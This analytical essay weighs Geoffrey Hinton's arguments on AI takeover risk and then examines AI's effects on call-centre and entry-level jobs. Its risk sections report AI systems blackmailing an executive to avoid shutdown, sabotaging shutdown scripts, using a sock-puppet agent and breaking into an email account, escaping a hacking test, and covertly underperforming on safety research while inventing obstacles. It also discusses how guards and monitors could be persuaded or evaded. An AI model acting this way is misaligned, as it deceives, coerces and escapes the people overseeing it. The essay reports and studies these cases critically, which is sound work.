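Hinton compares copies of a network, which share knowledge by averaging their connection strengths, with people, who have to use sentences. He estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits, according to what looks like a machine-made summary of one of his lectures on the website Stellar Moments. That is consistent with a 1951 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that printed English carries about one bit per letter because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. A 20-word sentence has about 100 letters.

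In the same summary, two copies of a network share a billion bits, so the ratio is

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000

For the larger network in Hinton's other example, whose copies exchange about a trillion bits, the ratio is ten billion. The size of the network probably explains why he writes "millions of times more efficient" in the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* and speaks of billions elsewhere. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, as Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 when they compared 17 languages. At that rate, a trillion bits would take

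10¹² ÷ 39 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or about 800 years of talking without a break. Hinton's own illustration, according to Stellar Moments, is a university with a thousand courses. A thousand students take one course each, and after a few years every one of them knows the content of all thousand.

These ratios overstate the difference in useful knowledge. Many of the bits in an exchange of weights are redundant, and engineers can compress them heavily with little loss. A 100-bit sentence can also have a large effect because the listener already knows so much. Hearing "the bridge is closed" can change a driver's whole route. Averaging works only between copies of the same network and happens mostly during training, so a chatbot doesn't normally learn something from one user and pass it to all its other copies. Still, the advantage is large enough to explain how a model can know far more than any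 one person.

Pooling alone would give AI only what people have already written down, but Hinton expects it to go further. At a conference in New York in May, he argued that a model can learn without new data by reasoning from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, then resolving the contradiction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton was delighted by that morning's news that an AI had proved a theorem of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In mathematics, a model can invent conjectures, test them and learn from its failures, much as AlphaGo became unbeatable at the board game Go by playing against itself. The method works less well in fields such as politics and business strategy, where nobody can check an answer quickly, and an AI would need skill in both to take over.

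### Why an AI might want control

An AI system with a goal also pursues subgoals, which are steps that help it reach the main goal. In Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), Hinton gives the example of a trip to America, which first requires getting to an airport. Developers have to let AI agents form subgoals, or the agents would be of little use. But some subgoals help with almost any goal. One is staying switched on, because a system that no longer exists can't finish its work. Another is gaining control. According to Ma, Hinton thinks that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because "that's the way to get stuff done".

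Staying on is useful for a wide range of goals, as a simple example shows. Suppose an AI can bring about ten outcomes, one of which is being switched off, and it ranks them in random order. Being switched off comes first only one time in ten, so in the other nine cases the AI does better by staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But developers do not pick goals at random, and a trained network may not pursue any single goal consistently. Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as evidence about today's models.

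Greater intelligence could make an AI safer in one respect. Hinton imagines an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that it should get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people want less carbon dioxide because they want a better world to live in. But he worries that understanding a wish doesn't make a system share it. He says AI systems at present mainly pursue whatever goal somebody gives them, rather than human well-being.

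An AI that does want to help has a reason to leave its off switch alone, provided that it is unsure what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Say an AI is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of costing the owner 20. If it acts at once, the owner can expect

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

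If it switches itself off, the owner gets 0. If it proposes the action and lets the owner decide, the owner will allow it when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, which is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The AI therefore does best by letting the owner decide. This result depends on the owner having good judgement. A superintelligent system might reasonably believe it knew better than its owner, and would then have much less reason to wait for permission. So uncertainty is a promising safeguard, but it weakens as the gap in intelligence grows.

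Hinton's usual evidence for self-preservation is a blackmail experiment that Anthropic ran in 2025. Its researchers put the model Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company, where it read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs. Most of the 16 models in the study, from several developers, resorted to blackmail at least occasionally. Hinton told Zhao that the AI does this "spontaneously". This is true in that nobody suggested blackmail, but the researchers had deliberately closed off the milder options and left the compromising emails where the model would find them. Claude blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55 per cent) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5 per cent), which may mean that tests understate the problem.

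Another group, Palisade Research, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of maths problems and warned it partway through that the computer was about to shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then repeated the experiment with instructions stating that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the sabotage disappeared. The model had probably been trying to finish its work, as Hinton's argument about subgoals predicts. This result is encouraging, but clearer instructions help only if a model is inclined to obey them.

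### Whether people could switch it off

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has suggested keeping a big button that turns AI off. Hinton thinks this would fail because a much more intelligent AI could persuade the person in charge of the button to leave it running, by saying that the electricity would fail and people would starve. As an example of getting things done by talking, he cites the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which Donald Trump never joined in person. He told One Decision that an AI might also interfere with the button's mechanism, since by then it could be deciding which data centre does which job. Destroying the machines would not be enough either. Hinton points out in the Bristol abstract that a digital system can survive the loss of all its hardware as long as somebody, or something, has stored its connection strengths.

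Experiments support the claim that AI is already about as persuasive as people. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the techniques that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

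However, someone who changes an opinion in an online debate risks nothing, while a guard who breaks the rules for an AI could lose their job or endanger their family. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and predict that AI will not become much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. No experiment has properly tested this prediction, partly because an ethics board would be unlikely to approve one.

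The arrangement of the guards matters as much as their willpower. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning over any one guard. If three guards must all agree before it can escape, and each decides independently, its chance is

0.3³ = 0.027

or under 3 per cent. If any one of a thousand employees could let it out, even a 1 per cent chance with each would make success almost certain. Independence is hard to guarantee, because the same AI would be talking to all of them and could use one to influence another.

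Hinton expects an AI that wants to avoid being switched off to put social pressure on the people in charge. An AI agent has already tried something similar on a small scale. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, because this would help it complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and backed the request. It also broke into a maintainer's email. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described the case at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. The agent was working on a challenge that people had given it and had no evident goal beyond that, but nobody had coached it to pressure the maintainers.

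### What other species can show

Digital Journal reported that Hinton said in Geneva there were "very few models" of far more intelligent things letting far less intelligent things have freedom. At the Toronto lectures, he said that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. These are different claims, because keeping their freedom would require much less of people than keeping control.

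People's treatment of other animals supports his pessimism about freedom. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that by 2018 wild mammals made up only about 4 per cent of all mammals by weight, while livestock made up 60 per cent and people 36 per cent. Nobody set out to wipe out most wild mammals. Wild animals declined mostly because people wanted the land, and an AI could do the same to people without hating them.

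There are also more examples of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones than Hinton allows. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, makes infected rats less afraid of cats, which helps it reach the cats it needs to reproduce. Ministers with no scientific training direct laboratories full of physicists. But the parasite's ability to do this took a very long time to evolve, and the gap between a minister and a physicist is tiny compared with the one Hinton has in mind. He compares people supervising superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

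The shortage of natural examples is still weak evidence about machines. Every animal Hinton could name evolved by competing to survive and reproduce, and nobody designed any of them to serve another species. In 1900 no flying animal weighed a tonne, but that was not evidence that a one-tonne aircraft couldn't fly. People deliberately changed the temperament of wolves by breeding the friendly ones into dogs, but dogs are less intelligent than their breeders, who could easily see which puppies bit. Hinton compares AI to a tiger cub, which makes a fine pet only if its owner can be sure it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up. With so few precedents, nobody can cite past success as a reason to assume coexistence will work.

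### Building an AI that cares

Hinton's one encouraging example is a baby, which gets a far more intelligent adult to do what it needs. He told Zhao that this took a great deal of evolution. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it. He therefore wants developers to build AI with something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people more than about itself. He expects technology executives to dislike the idea because it puts people in the baby's position, while they imagine themselves as the captain in *Star Trek*, who says "make it so" and gets the credit for a clever subordinate's work. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reported that by October 2026 he was saying people would survive only if AI cared about them.

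The comparison has problems. Mothers care about their children partly because they share genes. The biologist William Hamilton expressed this as a rule: evolution favours helping a relative when

r × B > C

where B is the benefit to the relative, C the cost to the helper and r their relatedness, which is one half for a mother and child. An AI and a person have no genes in common, so engineers would have to supply the motive themselves. Maternal care is also less reliable than Hinton suggests. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented mothers in many species, including humans, neglecting or abandoning infants when times were hard.

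A baby isn't free, because its mother decides what it eats and where it sleeps. If people lived with AI on those terms, they might be safe and comfortable, but they would have lost the freedom that Hinton spoke of in Geneva. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected in 2025 that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and that AI should preserve people's dignity and their power to make their own choices. Hinton would presumably reply that a superintelligence will have the power whether or not people like it, so its attitude towards them is the only thing left to decide.

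Caring about everyone is harder than caring about one child, because people want incompatible things. Hinton himself says that aligning AI with "human values" is like asking somebody to draw a line parallel to two lines at right angles to each other. A mother whose children are fighting can care about both of them and still has to stop one from hitting the other. People might agree on a minimum, such as not killing anybody, much more easily than on how an AI should settle a war or divide up wealth.

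Nobody knows how to build such care into an AI. Christiano helped invent the practice of training models on people's ratings, but Hinton warned in Toronto that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended. A model that cares about people and one that only seeks their approval will give the same answers only until people can't tell good work from bad, which is normally the case with a superintelligence.

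Hinton has suggested trying "lots and lots of bets" instead of one enormous computer. He told the New York audience that competition between bands of chimps had made human nature loyal to its own group and vicious to outsiders, and that competition between companies might likewise produce AI with little kindness towards people. But companies compete for customers, who don't want a vicious assistant, so competition should also favour AI that is pleasant to use. A model can be pleasant without caring about anybody, however.

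### Whether care would last

Future AI systems may be able to rewrite their own code, and building them to care about people gives little protection if they can delete that care. Hinton argued in December 2025 that they wouldn't want to. He told Zhao that most mothers would refuse an offer to turn off their maternal instincts because they know it would be bad for the baby. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a system that cares about people would judge a proposed change by its current goals and see caring less as a mistake. But the same reasoning applies to any goal, so an AI with a harmful one would be just as reluctant to lose it.

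Ten months later he seemed less confident. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, he questioned whether the urge to protect people could last in systems that surpass human abilities and change their own code. EconoTimes reported his remarks in *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), citing the Spanish news agency EFE.

He was right to ask, because a system can lose a goal without meaning to. Say each rewrite has a 99 per cent chance of leaving its care for people intact. After 100 rewrites, the chance that the care has survived is

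0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At 99.9 per cent reliability it would be about 0.90. The calculation assumes that the system never notices and repairs a mistake. A caring AI would have good reason to check its successors, and a very intelligent one should be good at it. But if its care has weakened slightly, it will be slightly less motivated to find the fault.

Models show early signs of reasoning about how to protect their goals. In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions during training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. This could somewhat reassure Hinton, since a caring AI would need to protect its care in the same way, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning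 could preserve bad goals. The behaviour was also only occasional, and reasoning about future training does not amount to controlling it.

Hinton's backup plan is to have benevolent AI systems restrain a rogue one. This works only if the benevolent systems are at least as powerful as the rogue system and recognise it in time. It would be a poor defence if all the systems came from the same faulty training method, because they might all turn rogue together.

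### The critics' case

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks Hinton confuses intelligence with ambition, and often says that the most intelligent people are rarely in charge. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, which favored it in social animals such as chimpanzees. They concluded that AI need not have this urge because it did not evolve that way.

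This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that cleverness automatically produces a tyrant. Hinton's argument about subgoals does not depend on an urge to dominate, only on a goal that is easier to reach with more control. LeCun's answer to that is to design the goals better. He wants systems that choose each action by minimising

total cost = cost of failing the task + cost of breaking a guardrail

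with guardrails that the system has no power to change. In the carbon dioxide example, killing people would achieve the task but break a guardrail, so the total cost would be enormous. When Hinton proposed maternal instincts in 2025, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. The two men agree on more than their public quarrel suggests, since both want to build the right motives into the machine. They disagree about how hard that is. A guardrail has to recognise a harmful plan, and a very intelligent planner will search through huge numbers of plans, including any that the guardrail wrongly scores as harmless.

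LeCun also compares worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about the safety of jet airliners in 1925, before anybody knew how to build one. Engineers eventually made jets safe, but they learned a lot of what they needed to know from crashes. In an October interview with the Guardian, which Constantin summarises, Hinton said, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." The jet comparison works for mistakes that people can survive and correct, but not for the first system that could prevent its own correction.

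Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is only one source of power and that people can decide how much power to give an AI. Banks already limit what any one employee can do, and factories have machines that shut off when something goes wrong. Companies could apply the same methods to AI by restricting its access, monitoring it and giving it responsibility only after it has done well in less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, over decades in some fields, which would leave time to notice problems. In their view, a takeover would require a long series of foolish decisions by people.

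This is probably the best argument against Hinton, because it doesn't require AI to stay weak or its goals to be harmless, but it does depend on developers being careful. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, although one would expect strong precautions in such a test at one of the richest AI companies. In September OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, some of them after it had added safeguards, according to Ma. Good behaviour in minor tasks would also be a poor guide to how a system will behave later if it is clever enough to know when it is being tested. The hacks make it harder to believe that ordinary caution will be enough, although OpenAI did find the intrusions and tighten its controls, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope.

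Some cognitive scientists reject the way Hinton describes AI. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, that he believes current models are conscious. His standard example is a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Somebody secretly puts a prism in front of the camera, so the chatbot points to the wrong place. When it learns about the prism, it says it had the subjective experience that the object was off to one side. Hinton thinks it would be using those words exactly as people do, because a subjective experience is only a way of describing how one's perception has gone wrong.

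Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, replied that researchers "are NOT creating beings" but interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of real beings. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and several colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that large models are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that lets people draw on what others have learned. Hinton's prism example doesn't settle whether an AI has experiences, because a model trained on human writing would probably produce that sentence either way.

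AI regulation could be just as urgent even if Hinton is wrong that AIs are beings, although Lichtenberg writes that much of the urgency would disappear. A chess program takes its opponent's queen without feeling anything, and an agent that resists a shutdown is a problem whatever it feels. Marcus himself has long campaigned for AI regulation. The cognitive scientists' arguments do weaken the mother-and-baby proposal, since a system that only imitates caring people might stop doing so when the imitation no longer fits the situation. If AI did turn out to be conscious, people would also have to ask what they owed it, and designing a being to love them more than itself would be harder to justify.

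### What recent evidence shows about control

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, reported that the company's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. This finding is more worrying than any single escape. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as capabilities research and about 10 per cent when it was presented as safety research. Staff saw it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. An earlier OpenAI model had shown almost no gap.

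OpenAI associated the drop with Astra's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. It thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. The finding is evidence that a model can act on its own judgement, hide that it is doing so and mostly get past the monitors, but not that Astra wanted power. This matters for any plan that uses other AI systems to help keep advanced AI safe.

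People can still read much of what a model "thinks", because developers have trained it to reason step by step in words. Researchers learned of many of these cases by reading that reasoning. Hinton told One Decision that he would not be surprised if AI systems developed their own language for thinking, which people could not understand. If that happened, tests like OpenAI's would have to rely much more on behaviour, which is easier to fake.

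METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published the broadest assessment in October 2026. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

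The review is reassuring about the models of mid-2026 but rather alarming about later ones, because developers are working hard to remove the limits on capability that METR was relying on. Jerry Kaplan, an AI industry veteran, discussed the rogue-agent incidents with Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, and still thinks the pessimists are mistaken. No AI in the known cases held on to power over people or prevented its developer from shutting it down for good. But the cases do show that several elements of Hinton's argument, including deception and interference with human oversight, already exist in systems that are not superintelligent.

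### How likely, and how soon

Hinton put the chance of human extinction within about 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, attacked the estimate on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026, saying "All of his predictions have been wrong" and calling the figure "not grounded on science". Three weeks later, Hinton answered in the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. He added that people had dismissed rogue agents talking to each other as science fiction a few years earlier, and that it had since happened.

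Huang exaggerated, because although Hinton was badly wrong about radiologists, he was right about neural networks for decades while most of his field was wrong. But Huang has a point about the figure, because nobody can count AI takeovers the way a bus company counts its crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection in 2024, arguing that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy because forecasters have neither past cases nor a tested theory to calculate them from.

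Hinton largely agrees. "We're all just making guesses," he told Zhao, and he admitted on Australian radio in September that this applies to the experts too. But the bus comparison doesn't depend on an exact figure, since most people would still wait for the next bus if the true chance were 2 per cent. It does assume that waiting does little harm. Somebody with a fatal illness might take a risky bus to the only hospital, and people who hope that AI will cure diseases see their situation somewhat similarly. Huang said in the same interview that laboratories that lack control of their AI should not ship it, and Hinton agrees.

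The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to make the guesswork more transparent in 2021 by dividing the argument into six steps. He estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The steps cover whether people will be able to build such systems by 2070, whether the systems will seek power and succeed, and whether the result would be a catastrophe. The third number, 0.40, was his estimate of the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. Raising it to 0.80 doubles the final probability and lowering it to 0.04 cuts that probability by nine-tenths, so two careful people can reach very different answers because they disagree about one step that nobody can measure. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

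Surveys show the same spread. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Hinton's estimate is well above these medians, but at least a third of the researchers in the 2023 survey also gave 10 per cent or more. The tournament and the survey both predate the incidents of 2026.

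Hinton explains why long-range forecasts of AI are so poor by comparing them to driving in fog. If 100 yards of fog block 99 per cent of the light from the car ahead, 200 yards block 99.99 per cent, so a driver can see the tail lights clearly at one distance and not at all at twice that. He thinks people can foresee a year or two of AI progress, but that five years is too far and ten is "much too far". By that standard, his 30-year estimate can't be much more than a statement of how worried he is.

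He has nevertheless become more worried. In November 2026 he told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating people (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026). He also thought that AI was close to designing its own successors without human help. Christiano went further at the Toronto lectures and saw a high risk of a takeover within three years and meaningful risks within six to twelve months.

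Forecasts of when AI will reach such abilities differ by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics, and now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040.

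These people are forecasting different things, and the institute's panel answered before most of the events that changed Patel's mind. The dates also affect what Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent means. If superintelligence is almost certain to arrive within his 30 years, as Patel's forecast suggests, the figure is roughly the chance that it then kills everyone. If it has only an even chance of arriving in that time, as the panel's dates roughly imply, the danger once it exists must be twice as high:

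0.10 ÷ 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.20 ÷ 0.5 = 0.40

Someone who accepts Hinton's figure but expects slow progress is therefore more pessimistic than he is about living with a more intelligent AI, though they would also have more time to learn how.

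## Will AI destroy jobs without creating new ones?

AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026, though it had probably led some employers to hire fewer young people. Hinton was right to say in Geneva that AI threatens call-centre jobs, but so far those jobs have disappeared more slowly than he implied. Nobody can yet test his larger claim, that a superintelligence would do even newly created jobs more cheaply than people. Economists have a counterargument, but it holds only while computing power is scarce.

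### When higher productivity costs jobs

Hinton contrasted health care, where people always need more, with call centres. The difference lies in the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly the quantity people buy responds when the price changes. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by g, and competition cuts the price in step, to 1/g of its old level. With an elasticity of e, customers then buy g^e times as much. Since each worker produces g times as much, employment changes by a factor of

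g^e ÷ g = g^(e−1)

If AI doubles productivity and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, employment falls by 29 per cent, because 2^(−0.5) is about 0.71. If the elasticity is 1.5, employment rises by 41 per cent. AI can therefore destroy jobs in one line of work and create them in another.

In June 2025, Hinton spoke on the podcast The Diary of a CEO about his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each reply used to take her 25 minutes and now takes five with a chatbot, so g is 5. Faster replies don't lead people to complain more, so the elasticity is near zero and the service needs about a fifth as many people to write them. Hinton also said that if doctors became five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much health care for the same price. That implies an elasticity of 1, which would keep every doctor in work but create no new posts.

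His niece works in health care too, so the argument applies better to particular tasks than to whole industries. Even for treatment, the evidence that people always want more is mixed. In the 1970s RAND, an American research organisation, randomly assigned thousands of people to insurance plans that charged them different shares of their medical bills. Its researchers estimated an elasticity of only about 0.2. At that elasticity, doubling productivity in the model would cut employment by 43 per cent.

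But treatment is often limited by things other than price. Where patients wait months because there are too few doctors, any extra appointments fill up immediately. Phenomenal World (2024) argues that health care creates its own demand, since every body eventually fails, and that the American system has needed more labour as it has bought more equipment. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reported that health care gained 17,000 jobs in November 2026 while the American economy as a whole lost 6,000, although health care had gained an average of 30,000 a month over the previous year. Hinton is probably right about health care for as long as shortages and ageing populations last.

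Elasticity can also change over time. The economist James Bessen found that machines removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth in nineteenth-century America, but the number of weavers grew because most people owned few clothes and bought many more as cloth got cheaper. Once people had enough, further price cuts increased sales only a little, and better machines did reduce the number of jobs. An industry that hires more people after adopting AI could later cut jobs for the same reason.

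### What has happened in call centres

The best-known study of AI in customer support found that it helped workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least experienced gained about 30 per cent and the best gained almost nothing, probably because the AI had learned from the best agents' conversations and was passing on their methods.

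NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), a plan by the Indian government's think tank, adds that no jobs were cut. But Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured each agent's output, not how many agents the company would need in the long run. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 15 per cent gain in productivity would cut employment by about 7 per cent. Call centres normally lose far more staff than that every year, so they could make this reduction without dismissing anybody.

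The assistant in that study was based on technology from 2020. Later systems talk to customers by themselves, and some experimental evidence supports Hinton's claim that they do the job as well as people. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported on a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer-service jobs in the Philippines, to an interview with either a person or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants the AI interviewed received 12 per cent more job offers and were more likely to still be in the job a month after starting. However, a call from an angry customer with an unusual problem doesn't follow a plan the way an interview does.

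The formula g^(e−1) assumes that a person is still doing the work. If AI handles a share s of all calls from start to finish, people keep their jobs only if the number of calls grows by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

The Indian start-up LimeChat told Reuters in 2025 that its bots handled 70 per cent of customer complaints for its clients and would reach 90 to 95 per cent within a year, according to a reprint in Inside Retail. At 70 per cent, customers would have to complain 3.3 times as often to keep all the human agents employed, and at 95 per cent, 20 times as often. LimeChat also said that a service costing about as much as three employees did the work of at least 15. These figures come from the company selling the service, but even if the true saving is half as large, it will tempt many employers.

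In India, job growth has nearly stopped in call centres, payroll and data handling, which employ about 1.65 million people. The industry added 177,000 workers in 2021–22 and 130,000 the following year, but fewer than 17,000 in each of the latest two years that Reuters reported, or about 1 per cent of the total. The early figures probably include a pandemic boom, so AI can't explain the whole slowdown. Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom* cites more direct evidence of AI's effect, a World Bank finding that job listings in South Asia fell by about 20 per cent after ChatGPT's release in the occupations most exposed to AI and least reliant on human judgement.

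NITI Aayog expects Indian customer-service employment to fall from 2–2.5 million in 2023 to 1.8 million by 2031 if nobody acts, or to rise to 3.1 million if government and industry take the right steps. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast. NITI Aayog's plan also recommends a large national training effort, which would benefit two of the plan's partners, a consultancy and the technology industry's association.

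The Philippines is the best counterexample to Hinton's view. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that contact centres there employed 1.68 million people in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024, and that their trade association forecast 1.73 million for 2026. The association's president said this growth "counters the common notion that AI brings about job displacement".

The economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that an industry can replace some workers while hiring others, and that it might have hired more without AI. Jobs in Philippine outsourcing are also growing more slowly than revenue. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that employment growth across the industry fell from 8.2 per cent in 2023 to a forecast 3.6 per cent in 2026. In July the industry's main association cut its 2028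 target from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, partly because of AI, according to Zapanta's *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*. The lower figure would mean fewer jobs than in 2025.

AI is one of several possible causes. Punongbayan calculates that the old target would have required 9.6 per cent annual growth, so it was probably always too ambitious. American politicians are also trying to bring call centres home, which may discourage clients from expanding in the Philippines. Official figures can hide losses, because Philippine employers may suspend workers for up to six months without dismissing them, a practice called "floating status". Ammachchi reports that one company allegedly did this to at least 1,500 people, though former employees blamed a cancelled contract.

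Philippine growth may also come at the expense of workers elsewhere. A company that closes a call centre in Ohio and opens a smaller one in Cebu, whose staff use AI, adds jobs in the Philippines but reduces the world total. US government forecasters expected the number of American customer service representatives to fall by about 5 per cent between 2023 and 2033, a slow decline for a job that AI can supposedly do already.

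Some companies relied on AI too soon and had to reverse course. The Swedish payments firm Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. Its chief executive told Reuters in September 2025 that the company was "trying to course correct", and NITI Aayog reports that Klarna resumed hiring people after admitting that chatbots had lowered the quality of its service. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in 2025 when it introduced a voice bot, then apologised and reversed the cuts within weeks. Other companies did not reverse course. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI had let it reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Klarna and the bank misjudged the AI of 2024 and 2025, so their reversals are poor evidence about what better systems will do.

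### Whether retraining can help

Hinton said no amount of retraining would counter AI in call centres. He is right if retraining means teaching agents to do the same job better, because a person who works 15 per cent faster still can't compete with a bot that costs a fifth as much. This reasoning doesn't apply to retraining for a different job, which governments have tested for decades.

In the largest American test of access to training money, the Department of Labor randomly divided jobseekers in 28 areas, giving some only advice and others advice plus access to the money. Two and a half years later, those with access were not earning noticeably more. This was partly because many in the other group found training elsewhere, so the groups differed only somewhat in how much training they received.

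Studies of more specific programmes have found larger benefits. Benjamin Hyman examined an American scheme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so he could compare similar workers whose applications went to different officials. Those who entered the scheme earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although by the end their annual earnings were no longer higher. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that train low-paid people for jobs that local employers want to fill, for example in information technology and health care. These programmes raised earnings by well over a tenth, and in the best cases by about a third.

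"No amount" is therefore too strong, at least for now. But the successful programmes screened applicants carefully and turned many away, so a government couldn't expect the same results from enrolling every call-centre worker in Manila. The programmes also need vacancies for their trainees to fill. When Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of young French jobseekers who received help finding work, they found that those who got help did better partly at the expense of those who didn't. If AI reduces the total number of jobs, training may mostly affect who gets the remaining ones. Punongbayan asks "upskill into what?" and wants governments to judge courses by whether trainees find jobs, keep them and earn more.

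### Young workers and the wider economy

In the United States, the clearest sign of displacement is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP that covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, and compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. The ratio is

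0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

so employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

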